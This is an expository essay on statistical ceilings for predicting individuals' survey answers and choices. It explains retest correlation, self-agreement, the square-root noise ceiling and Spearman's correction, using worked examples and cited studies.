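# Whether a model could predict a person better than their own repeated answers

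## What it means to predict a person better than their repeated answers

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose an interviewer asks Marta how she feels about a charge for driving into the centre of her city, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). She says 5. Two weeks later the interviewer asks again in the same words, and she says 6. As far as she knows, nothing happened in between to change her mind, and she would probably stand by either answer.

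Psychologists, economists and market researchers build models that predict what a particular person will answer. Many recent ones are large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) that are given a description of a person and answer in that person's place. To judge such a model, its builders need to know the highest possible score. Since Marta does not reliably repeat her own answers, they commonly take the rate at which people match their earlier answers as the limit. Whether that limit is real is partly a question of arithmetic, but what a model would achieve by passing it depends on what "better" means.

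### Agreement and correlation

If the interviewer could ask Marta the question a hundred times and erase her memory of it after each, her answers might average 5.4. That average would be the stable component of her answer. The rest would be noise, −0.4 in her 5 and +0.6 in her 6. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement error, calls the stable component the "true score". The name is misleading because the definition doesn't imply that 5.4 is what Marta really wants.

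Researchers can't erase a person's memory of their first answer, so they usually just ask the same question twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 US adults answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and then answer them again two weeks later. The two answers matched 79.5% of the time. The reasons they list for the mismatches include measurement error, people's own uncertainty and real changes in attitude. Real changes lower the match rate without making either answer less reliable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) therefore treats human retest figures as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are, and some of the figures it uses come from a panel surveyed two years apart.

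The 79.5% is an average of self-agreement, the share of questions on which a person picks the same option both times. If Marta answers 50 questions twice and gives the same answer to 40 of them, her self-agreement is 80%. Calculating it requires one person's answers to many questions.

Correlation is calculated from many people's answers to one question. The table shows how Marta and four neighbours answered the road charge question on two occasions. The average answer was 4 both times, and the last column gives the product of each person's two distances from that average.

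| | First answer | Second answer | Product of distances from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 3 | (−2) × (−1) = 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | (−1) × (−2) = 2 |
| David | 4 | 4 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Marta | 5 | 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Femi | 6 | 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. The first answers have a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2, and so do the second answers. The products in the last column average 8/5 = 1.6. Correlation is that average divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, here 1.6 / √(2 × 2) = 0.8. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when people who were above the average the first time are above it by a similar amount the second time. A correlation between two rounds of answers to the same question is called a retest correlation, written r.

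So r is 0.8, which most survey researchers would be happy with, yet only David gave the same answer twice. A survey made up entirely of questions with this pattern of answers would have high retest correlations and an average self-agreement of 20%.

People can also match their own earlier answers often while the retest correlation is low. Suppose ten people say twice whether hospitals should treat emergency patients who cannot pay. Eight say yes both times, one says yes and then no, and one says no and then yes. Eight out of ten match themselves, but the retest correlation is about −0.11, because the only person who said no the first time was not the one who said no the second time. When nearly everyone agrees, most people match themselves, but there is little variation between people to correlate. Real surveys are less extreme, but one measure still cannot be calculated from the other. Alongside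 their 79.5%, Park and colleagues report a retest correlation of 0.76 for questions with ordered options and 0.88 for yes/no questions.

Retest correlation has a second use. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from the stable component, and if the noise on the two occasions is unrelated and equally large, r is equal to it. In the table, then, 1.6 of the variance of 2 would be lasting differences between the five neighbours and 0.4 would be noise. (Five people are far too few to estimate this. The numbers only show the arithmetic.)

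Graded agreement, a measure between exact matching and correlation, gives partial credit for near misses. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 people 88 questions a second time and scored each pair of numerical answers as 1 minus the distance between them divided by the range of the scale. Marta's answers are one point apart on a scale with a range of 6, so she scores 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. The average score in the study was 81.72%.

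This sort of score can be high even for a model that has no information about individuals. In the table, the neighbours' first answers miss their second answers by 0.8 points on average, for a score of 0.87. Suppose a model predicts 4 for everyone, which is the item mean (the average answer of all respondents to the question). Its predictions miss by 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 points, an average of 1.2, for a score of 0.80. Someone could correctly report that the model reaches 92% of people's own consistency, although it cannot distinguish Ben from Femi. Its correlation with the answers is undefined, because a constant has no variance.

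The danger also exists in real studies. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on LLMs as stand-ins for human respondents and found six that compared LLM predictions with each participant's answers over several questions. All six averaged some measure of error or agreement, and none reported how well the item mean would have done. For choices, the counterpart of the item mean is the option respondents pick most often. In the survey data of Park and colleagues, always predicting that option matched 59.3% of answers.

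### The ceiling inference

Here, a ceiling is the highest score that any predictor could reach on a particular measure, given the noise. For texts that people label by emotion, Inoshita (2026) argues in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that a ceiling is meaningless until we specify whether the model must match one randomly drawn labeller, the majority of labellers, or the whole spread of their labels.

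A common inference is that if people match their own answers only 80% of the time, no model can match those answers more than 80% of the time. The equivalent inference for correlations is that if people's repeated answers correlate at 0.76, no model's predictions can correlate with their answers above 0.76.

In survey simulation, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) takes the correlation between two human samples as the "maximum attainable correlation". *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports the accuracy of LLM copies of individual people as a percentage of those people's retest consistency. In data annotation, where people label texts so that a program can learn from the labels, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and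 Smailović, 2016) is that agreement between annotators is an upper bound on the program's performance.

Some studies compare different people's answers rather than one person's repeated answers. Maier and colleagues split the respondents to each of 57 product surveys into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings. Mozetič and colleagues compared different annotators, and also measured self-agreement by giving some tweets to the same annotator twice. Self-agreement was higher than agreement between annotators in all but one of the datasets for which they had both figures. As in the retest case, these comparisons are between one noisy human measurement and another, and the result is then treated as the most that anything could achieve.

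The inference has surprisingly little support. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for its origin with the help of a professional search service and found many papers that assert it but none that cites a source for it. They also found 20 language-processing systems, in six papers, that had scored above the annotators' agreement. Those counterexamples are weaker than they appear, because researchers in the field often score the program with one statistic and the annotators with another. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by simulating annotators and using the same statistic for the program and the annotators, and the program still scored higher. Their two simulated annotators followed the same rule, so, as they point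 out, the result also holds for a single annotator who labels everything twice.

Marta's 5 was an earlier answer with its own noise, not a prediction of her 6. Comparing the two answers therefore involves noise on both sides, whereas a model's prediction need not have any. This leaves room for a model to score above the retest figure, by an amount that has to be derived and that differs between correlations and choices. The inference may persuade people anyway because it sounds like a remark about self-knowledge, that nobody is better placed than Marta to say what Marta thinks. It is safe to make the weaker claim that noise in the answers limits how well any model can score. In the simulations of Richie and colleagues, the program tended to do worse when the annotators agreed less. Richie and colleagues suspect that some writers who speak of a "ceiling" mean only this weaker claim.

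### Three claims about a model

"The model knows Marta better than her own answers do" can mean at least three things.

Predicting a person better than her repeated answers can mean that the model predicts her next answer better than her last answer does. This meaning is the easiest to check. It requires her first answer, a prediction the model makes without seeing her second, and then her second answer. The result can still depend on the measure. If she answers 5 and then 6, a prediction of 5.5 is closer to her second answer than her first answer was, but neither matches it exactly.

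It can mean that the model estimates her stable component better than one answer does. Nobody observes the 5.4 directly, so a test has to rely on repeated answers from many people and some assumptions about noise. Predictor validity, written v, is the correlation between a model's predictions and people's stable components. A single answer has its own validity, and the claim is that the model's is higher. There is room for improvement because single answers are not very good measures of the stable component. Using the retest data of *Twin-2K-500*, Ahn and colleagues attributed 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the item means to stable differences and 38.8% to noise. They also found that people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered only 58% of the stable part that is specific to a person on a particular question, apart from any general habit of answering high or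 low. The rest was missed because of noise in those earlier answers.

A model that predicts the next answer better usually also estimates the stable component better, but not always. Suppose Marta supports the road charge more on days when she has sat in traffic. A model with access to live traffic data could predict her answer of 6 without estimating her stable 5.4 any better, because it would be predicting the temporary part of her answer. Derivations of a ceiling normally rule this out by assuming that predictions are unrelated to the noise, an assumption Ahn and colleagues state explicitly.

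It can also mean that the model identifies Marta's wish more accurately than her answer does. Her wish is what she wants to happen in a given case, whether or not a particular answer expresses it. Repeated answers alone cannot settle this claim, however many there are, because the same pressure or misreading could affect all of them. Settling it would also require other evidence, such as what she says when she has time to think, or what she does when she finds out what her answer led to.

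A model can predict a person's answers better than their own repeated answers do and still be wrong about what the person wants. In a hypothetical example, Marta checks in at her clinic on a screen where she must answer whether the clinic may pass her medical records to outside companies. The "yes" box is already ticked. Marta does not want her records shared and has told her doctor so, but she is usually in a hurry, and at eight visits out of ten she presses "continue" without reading. At the other two, she reads the question and unticks the box.

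"Yes" is her modal answer, the one she would give most often if asked many times. A model with access to thousands of check-ins learns that hurried patients leave the tick alone, so it predicts "yes" for her every time and is right at 80% of visits. Her previous answer predicts her next one less accurately. If her answers are independent from visit to visit, two successive answers are both "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both "no" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they match only 68% of the time, twelve points below the model's accuracy. The model may also have a very accurate estimate of her stable tendency to leave the tick alone. But if the clinic removed the question and acted on the model's prediction, it would share her records after every visit, whereas her own hurried answers would have prevented this after one visit in five.

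## Why the ceiling on correlation is higher than the retest correlation

For answers on a scale, such as Marta's 5 and 6 on the road charge, a few lines of algebra give the highest correlation any model could reach. Much of that algebra is over a century old. It depends on assumptions that real surveys often violate, and each kind of violation shifts the ceiling differently.

### The true-score model

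Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, noticed in the early 1900s that repeated measurements of one person's mental ability differed in what he called an "accidental" way. In a 1904 paper, he argued that accidental variation in either of two measurements weakens the correlation between them. Traub (1997), in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, dates classical test theory from that paper. Lord and Novick (1968) gave the theory a systematic form in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*.

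Their definitions, which Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, adapt, are the ones used earlier for Marta's answers. With X for the answer, T for the stable component and E for the noise on a given occasion, they give

X = T + E

Since T is an average, each person's noise must average zero over many repetitions, whether their T is high or low. Noise and the stable component are therefore uncorrelated across the population. *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory* (Novick, 1965) derives the theory's axioms in a similar way, from a rule for sampling answers and the assumption that their variance is finite and positive. The equation X = T + E is therefore true by definition and adds no information about Marta, but it lets us split the variance. Because T and E are uncorrelated, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E),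 and reliability is Var(T) / Var(X).

The derivation depends on several assumptions that could be false. T must be the same on both occasions, the noise must be equally large on both, and the noise on one must be unrelated to the noise on the other. The model's predictions must also be unrelated to the noise in the answers researchers score them against.

### From reliability to the ceiling

The average product of 1.6 in the table of Marta and her neighbours is a covariance. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances.

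In a retest, the two answers are T + E₁ and T + E₂. Multiplying these out gives the covariance of T with itself, the covariance of T with each noise term, and the covariance of the two noise terms with each other. All but the first are zero, so

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Var(T).

Both answers have variance Var(X), so the retest correlation is Var(T) / Var(X). That is the reliability, r.

Now replace the first answer with a model that knows everyone's stable component exactly. Its covariance with the second answer is still Var(T), but its predictions contain no noise and so vary less than answers do. The divisor shrinks:

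Corr(T, X₂) = Var(T) / (√Var(T) × √Var(X)) = √(Var(T) / Var(X)) = √r.

Whenever r lies strictly between 0 and 1, √r is larger than r.

A real model knows the stable components imperfectly. If its predictions, P, have validity v, their covariance with T is v × √Var(P) × √Var(T). The noise in the second answer adds nothing to this, so dividing by the standard deviations of P and X₂ leaves

Corr(P, X₂) = v√r.

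Because v cannot exceed 1, the ceiling is √r. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, a tutorial from visual neuroscience, proves this more generally. It uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on covariances, to show that no rule for turning information about a case into a prediction can do better. Only the stable component itself, or a stretched or shifted copy of it, reaches the ceiling.

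The same formula applies to Marta's earlier answer as a prediction. Liu and colleagues explain that reliability is also the squared correlation between answers and stable components, so a single answer has a validity of √r and scores √r × √r = r. A model beats the retest exactly when v√r > r, that is, when v > √r. This means its predictions must correlate more strongly with people's stable components than one answer from each person does.

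If r is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a model needs a validity above 0.80 to beat the retest. The table compares several ways of predicting a fresh answer, with squared error in units of the variance of answers.

| Prediction | Validity | Correlation with the fresh answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean for everyone | undefined | undefined | 1.00 |
| Earlier answer, unchanged | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
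| Earlier answer, pulled towards the mean | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Model with validity 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Model with validity 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Stable component | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Predicting a person's new answer from their earlier one gives an error equal to the difference between the two answers' noise terms, so the mean squared error is twice the noise variance, 2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.72. The stable component differs from the new answer only by the new answer's noise, so using it as the prediction gives a mean squared error of 0.36. No model without access to that noise can get below 0.36.

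The model with validity 0.70 has a lower correlation than the earlier answer but also a slightly lower squared error. The earlier answer's squared error is higher because, left unchanged, it is too extreme as a prediction. Someone who gives an unusually high answer probably had some upward noise that day. Multiplying each person's distance from the mean by 0.64 corrects for this and lowers the squared error to 0.59. The two model rows assume that the models' predictions are already on the best scale. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions that are all two points too high would have the same correlation but a much larger squared error. A claim that a model predicts better than people's own answers should therefore come with the measure used and, if that is squared error, the result for the corrected earlier answer.

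In Park and colleagues' survey data, the retest correlation for questions with ordered options was 0.76, which would put the ceiling at about 0.87 if the assumptions held.

### Why some papers call r itself the ceiling

Researchers disagree about whether the ceiling is r or √r. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of brain scans made to study the mental images that sounds evoke, defines its noise ceiling for the average of two responses as the reliability, which is the variance of the signal divided by the total variance. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models' scores with average human ratings, uses the square root of the reliability. The reliabilities it reports for averages of eight ratings, 0.72 to 0.84, correspond to ceilings of about 0.85 to 0.92.

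The retest correlation, r, and its square root, √r, can both be correct ceilings, because they can describe the same limit on different scores. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variance in answers that a set of predictions accounts for. When the predictions are on their best linear scale, R² equals the squared correlation. A perfect predictor correlates √r with fresh answers, so it explains a share r of their variance.

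It is a mistake to compare a model's correlation with the retest correlation r, which is the cap on explained variance. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, credit van Bree and colleagues (2025) with showing that researchers often make this mistake and that it can produce inflated or misleading scores. If r is 0.64, a model that correlates 0.64 with people's answers would appear to reach 100% of the ceiling, though its validity would be only 0.80. A perfect model would correlate 0.80 with people's answers and so score 125%.

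Confusing correlation with explained variance also makes the retest look better than it is. People's earlier answers correlate with their later ones at 0.64, so they explain 0.64², or 41%, of the variance. A perfect predictor correlates at 0.80 and explains 64%. A model without noise could likewise exceed, in principle, the "maximum attainable correlation" that Maier, Rismal and colleagues used for purchase intent.

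Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) avoid the confusion in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* by reporting two human baselines. They asked 304 people and 16 LLMs how likely someone would be to attribute various physical features to a woman, a man or a non-binary person. The first baseline is the correlation between a typical rater's answers and the average of all the other raters' answers. The second is the square root of the reliability of the averaged ratings, which they describe as the approximate score of an ideal model. A model that scored between the two would predict the average better than a typical rater does, but could still improve.

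### Memory, change and shared noise

If Marta remembers that she said 5 and repeats it to seem consistent, the −0.4 of noise in her first answer appears again in her second. The noise on the two occasions is then positively correlated, which raises the retest correlation above the reliability. According to Traub, the American psychologist Truman Kelley objected in 1923 to estimating reliability by repeating a test, because memory could carry errors over from one round to the next.

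The ceiling is guaranteed to be higher than the retest correlation only when people answer the second time without relying on memory of their first answers. Suppose that reliability is 0.50 and memory raises the retest correlation to 0.64. Taking the square root of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.80, but a model that hasn't seen the first answers can reach only √0.50, or about 0.71. To beat the retest, it would need a validity of about 0.91, since 0.91 × 0.71 is roughly 0.64. If memory raised the retest correlation above 0.71, no such model could beat it.

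Waiting longer before asking again gives people more time to forget their earlier answers, but also more time to change. Traub quotes Marion Richardson and Frederic Kuder, who argued in 1937 that a longer interval cannot remove the memory problem because people's abilities grow by different amounts in the meantime. If every neighbour's support for the road charge rose by one point, the correlation would stay the same, but when some people change more than others, the retest correlation falls below the reliability of the answers on either occasion. Spearman (1910) had already responded to a version of this objection, that practice or fatigue might change what the later measurement measured.

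When people change between interviews, the ceiling depends on how recent the model's information is. Suppose answers have a reliability of 0.80 on each occasion, and people's stable components on the two occasions correlate at 0.80. The retest correlation is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so the usual calculation again gives a ceiling of √0.64, or 0.80. A model given everyone's exact current stable component could reach √0.80, or about 0.89. A model given only the stable components from the first interview could reach 0.80 × 0.89, or about 0.72. The calculated ceiling is therefore too low for the first model and too high for the second, although both could still beat the retest correlation.

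Maier, Gruaz and colleagues found a related problem in brain recordings. One common method estimates noise from how much responses to the same stimulus vary across repetitions. If the reproducible part of the response differs from one to the next, for instance because the repetitions come from different people, the method counts those differences as noise and understates the ceiling.

Memory raises the retest correlation and uneven change lowers it, and a single pair of interviews can't separate the two effects. Both could be present to some degree over the two-week gap that Park and colleagues chose.

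A model can also get above √r by predicting the noise, as one with live traffic data might do for Marta. Let w be the correlation between a model's predictions and the noise in the answers it has to predict. The term for noise no longer drops out of the covariance, and the model's score becomes

v√r + w√(1 − r).

When r is 0.64, the correlation is 0.8v + 0.6w. A model with v at 0.70 and w at 0.50 would score 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86, which is above the supposed ceiling of √r = 0.80, even though the model tracks the stable components less well than a single answer does. When r is below 0.5, a model could exceed √r without predicting the stable components, if it predicted the noise well enough.

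Traffic data would be a legitimate way to predict Marta's next answer. Shared noise is more often an accident of how researchers collect their data. If they interview Marta and ask the scored questions on the same afternoon, her bad mood may affect both, and the model will score higher by picking it up. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* notes that measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as weaken it, and gives separate correction formulas for correlated errors. A safer design would collect the model's information on one day and the answers it must predict on another.

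### Spearman's correction

Running v√r backwards gives an estimate of validity. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.72 with people's answers and r is 0.64, then v is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. This is a special case of Spearman's correction for unreliability, which estimates how strongly two things would correlate if researchers could measure both without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

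Spearman's first use of the correction started a quarrel with Karl Pearson, the statistician who had developed the correlation coefficient. Pearson had found that brothers resembled each other equally in body and mind, with correlations of about 0.5. Spearman applied his correction to the mental traits and got 0.8, which amounts to dividing 0.5 by 0.625. Pearson replied that the formula was "clearly wrong" because it could give correlations above 1. As Traub recounts, Spearman answered in 1910 that sampling error could cause this, and that researchers should then set the value to 1.

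Sampling error can push a corrected correlation above 1. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. The correction divides by the square root of the reliability, so errors in the reliability estimate have a larger effect when that estimate is small. If a small retest sample gave r as 0.45 when it was really 0.64, a model with an observed correlation of 0.72 would get a validity of 0.72 / √0.45, or about 1.07.

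But a value above 1 can also mean that an assumption has failed. Uneven change between interviews makes r too low and the estimate of v too high. Shared noise raises the observed correlation, which also makes the estimate of v too high. Memory makes r too high and the estimate of v too low. William Brown, a critic of Spearman's, argued in 1910 that measurement errors weren't random. Spearman conceded that they could be linked, for example if someone was ill during both tests, and recommended a better experimental design. Improving the design is better than rounding the estimate down to 1, which hides the sign that an assumption may have failed.

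The full formula also covers models that give different predictions on different runs, as LLMs often do. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained image models to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures would seem to people. They trained ten versions of each model, with different random starting points and orders of training images, and used the average correlation between the versions' predictions as the model's reliability. They set the ceiling at the square root of the product of human reliability and model reliability.

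With human reliability at 0.64 and model reliability at 0.81, the ceiling drops from 0.80 to 0.72. If the model is only as reliable as the people, the ceiling drops to √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.64, the same as the retest correlation. A simulated Marta with the real Marta's stable views and the same inconsistency would therefore only match the retest. To do better, the simulation has to be more consistent than she is, for example because its answers are averaged over several runs.

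### Estimating the ceiling for a group

Reliability depends on both the population and the question. The five neighbours have a stable variance of 1.6 and a noise variance of 0.4, so the ceiling is √0.8, or 0.89. If the interviewer had surveyed only members of a motorists' club, whose stable variance is a quarter as large, the same noise would give a reliability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.71, although nobody had become less consistent. Reliability also averages over individuals. Ben might give the same answer every time while Marta drifts between 4 and 7, and we couldn't tell from r or √r which of them is easier to predict.

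The formula in *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows this dependence on the group. It estimates the ceiling for datasets in which several people rate each item, such as a recording of speech. The items correspond to survey respondents, and different people's ratings of an item correspond to one respondent's repeated answers. The method first estimates how much noise remains in each item's average rating by dividing the variance of that item's ratings by the number of raters. It then subtracts the mean of these estimates from the variance of the average ratings across items, divides the result by that same variance, and takes the square root. Unlike some older reliability measures, the method allows items to differ in how many ratings they have and in how much raters disagree about them.

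Cumlin found that a program's predictions of speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with average ratings across 2,500 clips, where the estimated ceiling was 0.95. Among clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. The ratings of those clips were less reliable, which explains only part of the program's poor result.

If the estimate is correct, its square should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of ratings. Cumlin knew of no public dataset with two rounds, so he created them by randomly splitting the raters of four existing datasets in half.

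| Dataset | Square of the estimated ceiling | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech) | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech) | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (music) | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The two figures are close for three of the four datasets. SOMOS is the exception, but taking square roots gives ceilings of 0.51 and 0.54, a small enough difference for most purposes. When Cumlin split each item's ratings instead of splitting the raters, the SOMOS figures were both 0.281, and the largest gap was for MERP, at 0.478 against 0.502.

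These results are good evidence that the arithmetic works on real ratings with uneven noise, but much weaker evidence about the assumption of unrelated noise. Cumlin reports that the covariance between the halves' noise was below 10⁻¹⁸ in every dataset. Real data rarely produce a value so close to zero, and since each split yields only one pair of averages per item, the calculation may have been unable to detect shared noise. The halves also came from a single round of ratings by different people, so nobody could have remembered an earlier answer or changed their mind over two weeks.

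## The ceiling on agreement in choices, and the experiments that test it

Many questions are answered with a choice rather than a number on a scale. Voters are for or against the road charge, and Marta either lets her clinic share her records or doesn't. The usual score for such questions is the share of a model's predictions that match people's answers. The square-root rule for correlations doesn't give the ceiling on this score, so that ceiling has to be derived separately.

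### A single yes/no question

Suppose a person says yes to a question with probability p every time, whatever they said before. Two answers are both yes with probability p² and both no with probability (1 − p)², so the person's self-agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

If a person picks one of two options with probability p, a model that always predicts their more likely answer is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). When p is 0.9, the model is right 90% of the time, while two independent answers from the person agree 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01).

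The model gains those eight points by never varying. A perfect imitator, which says yes at random nine times out of ten, matches the person's next answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as the person's self-agreement. It loses accuracy when it says no, because the person will probably say yes. So for choices, as for correlations, a perfect statistical copy of someone only equals the retest, and it does worse than a crude model that always gives the person's usual answer. Researchers who use LLMs have to choose between these approaches, either taking the LLM's most probable answer or drawing one at random according to its probabilities.

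| Probability of the modal answer | Self-agreement (and perfect imitator) | Always predicting the modal answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

If m is the probability of a person's most likely answer, the difference is (1 − m)(2m − 1), which is at most 12.5 percentage points. A model can't predict people better than their own repeated answers if they always give the same answer or answer at random.

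Real models sometimes get the modal answer wrong. Suppose m is the same for every question and a model picks the modal answer on a share c of them. Its expected score is cm + (1 − c)(1 − m). A person's earlier answer matches their modal answer with probability m, so its expected score is the same expression with m in place of c. The model therefore beats the retest exactly when c exceeds m. With m at 0.9, a model that picks the modal answer on 95% of questions scores 86%, against 82% for the retest, but one that picks it on 85% scores 78%. For correlations, the equivalent condition was that the model's validity exceed that of a single answer.

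### Many questions

Most retest studies ask each question only twice, so they can't estimate p for each one. They report the average self-agreement, a, which doesn't determine the ceiling. For example, two people might both match themselves on 82% of questions. One gives their modal answer with probability 0.9 on every question, so the best possible model scores 90%. The other answers 64 questions out of 100 the same way every time and tosses a coin for the remaining 36, so they match themselves on 64 + 18 = 82 questions, and the best possible model also scores 82%.

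In general, the best possible score on yes/no questions lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The lower limit holds because (1 − m)(2m − 1) can't be negative when m is at least a half. The upper limit comes from solving a = m² + (1 − m)² for m on a single question. Plotted against a, the solution curves downwards, so when self-agreement varies between questions, the average m is lower than the formula gives for the average a. A perfect model reaches the upper limit only when people are equally uncertain about every question, and it does no better than the lower limit when every question is either settled or equally likely to get either answer.

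If we double each score and subtract 1, so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the upper limit is the square root of self-agreement. Self-agreement a becomes 2a − 1, and the upper limit becomes √(2a − 1).

When self-agreement is 75%, the ceiling can be anywhere from 75% to 85%, and most sets of questions probably fall somewhere between those limits. Suppose a person's leaning on a question is a stable part plus noise, both following bell curves centred on zero, and the person says yes when the leaning is above zero. If leanings on two occasions correlate at r, the answers match 1 − arccos(r)/π of the time, and a model given the stable part is right 1 − arccos(√r)/π of the time. When r is 0.71, self-agreement is 75% and the ceiling is 82%.

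With more than two options, self-agreement on one question is the sum of the options' squared probabilities. One term in that sum is m², so m can't be larger than the square root of self-agreement, and averaging over questions gives √a as a simple upper bound. If people match themselves on 64% of questions with four options, no model can be right more than 80% of the time. People also sometimes repeat their less usual answers, and accounting for this lowers the limit to about 79%.

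These limits assume that the two answers are independent and that p stays the same. Someone with p at 0.9 who remembers and repeats their first answer half the time matches themselves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 91% of the time, while a model that hasn't seen the first answer can match them at most 90% of the time. People who firmly change their minds match themselves less often, even though each answer was predictable when they gave it. On yes/no questions, average self-agreement clearly below 50% would suggest such changes, because independent answers with a constant p match at least half the time.

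### Showing the same image twice

Vision researchers can repeat a question with less risk that people remember their answer, because one patch of random visual noise looks much like another. They call this a double-pass experiment.

Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, used the range from a to (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 to judge models of people looking for a faint striped patch. In each trial, two noisy displays appeared for 80 milliseconds each, half a second apart, and the observer pressed a button to say which contained the patch. The other display contained only noise or, in some experiments, a patch with its stripes turned sideways. To measure self-agreement, Neri ran blocks of 100 trials in which the last 50 repeated the first 50 in a different order. Nine observers completed about 23,000 of these trials in the basic task, two completed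 about 4,200 in the version with sideways stripes, and six completed about 20,000 in a variant with extra reference patterns on the screen.

One model gave each part of the display a fixed weight, added up the results and chose the display with the larger total. Over all observers and conditions, it matched people's choices more often than people repeated them (p < 10⁻⁵). It stayed below the upper limit, and its scores did not differ detectably from the midpoint between the repeat rate and that limit. For an observer who repeats 75% of their choices, the upper limit is 85%, so a model at the midpoint would predict about 80% of their choices correctly.

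This model had an unfair advantage because Neri estimated its weights from the observers' own responses, including those from the first half of the repeated blocks. It could therefore have picked up some of the noise in those responses. A second model avoided this problem because it had no free parameters to fit to anyone's answers. It used the target patch itself as its template and divided the result by a measure of the display's total response to vertical and horizontal stripes. This model also beat self-agreement (p < 10⁻⁶) and scored near the middle of the range.

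This is the best evidence here that a model can predict people's choices better than their own repeated answers do. It also shows that the model may need to know very little about a person. The second model had no free parameters, so it made the same prediction for everyone who saw the same displays. It could beat an observer's own repeated response only because observers respond to such displays in similar ways.

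An easy task can also account for part of a high match rate. If an observer picks the correct display three times out of four, a program that always picks the correct one will match them on 75% of trials without predicting any of their mistakes. Neri computed a baseline for models that ignore the random noise on each trial, to identify cases where an easy task might be raising the match rate. This baseline serves the same purpose as the item mean in a survey.

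*Modeling second-order boundary perception* (DiMattina and Baker, 2019) compared a modal predictor with an imitator almost directly. Observers judged whether the boundary between two regions of texture tilted left or right. Five observers saw 1,000 images twice, and the model for each observer learned from 3,000 other images, so it could not fit the noise in the answers it predicted. The model calculated the probability that the observer would say "right". Its deterministic version gave the more probable answer, and its stochastic version chose at random, answering "right" with the calculated probability.

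When both versions used the same pooling method, the deterministic version typically fell short of self-agreement by 0.9 or 2.2 percentage points, depending on whether the fitting procedure favoured smooth weights. This shortfall was within the margin of error for at least four of the five observers. The stochastic version fell short by 7.5 or 8.8 points, and this shortfall was outside the margin of error for all five. The two versions used the same learned weights, so random answering alone accounts for the gap between them.

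DiMattina and Baker explain the gap with an observer who says "right" the first time and is 80% likely to say it again. The deterministic model says "right" and matches the second answer 80% of the time, while the stochastic one matches it less often. This example covers only the occasions when the observer gives the usual answer first. If the chance of "right" is 80% on both passes, overall self-agreement is only 68%, by the same arithmetic as for Marta's clinic form, and the deterministic model beats it by 12 points. DiMattina and Baker describe the double-pass figure as an upper bound on the model's performance, but their example contradicts this once all the first answers are counted.

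Their deterministic model didn't exceed self-agreement. The model may have been imperfect, but the ceiling may also have been only slightly higher than self-agreement. Observers judged some images almost perfectly and did no better than chance on others. If most answers were either nearly certain or nearly random, the ceiling would have been close to self-agreement.

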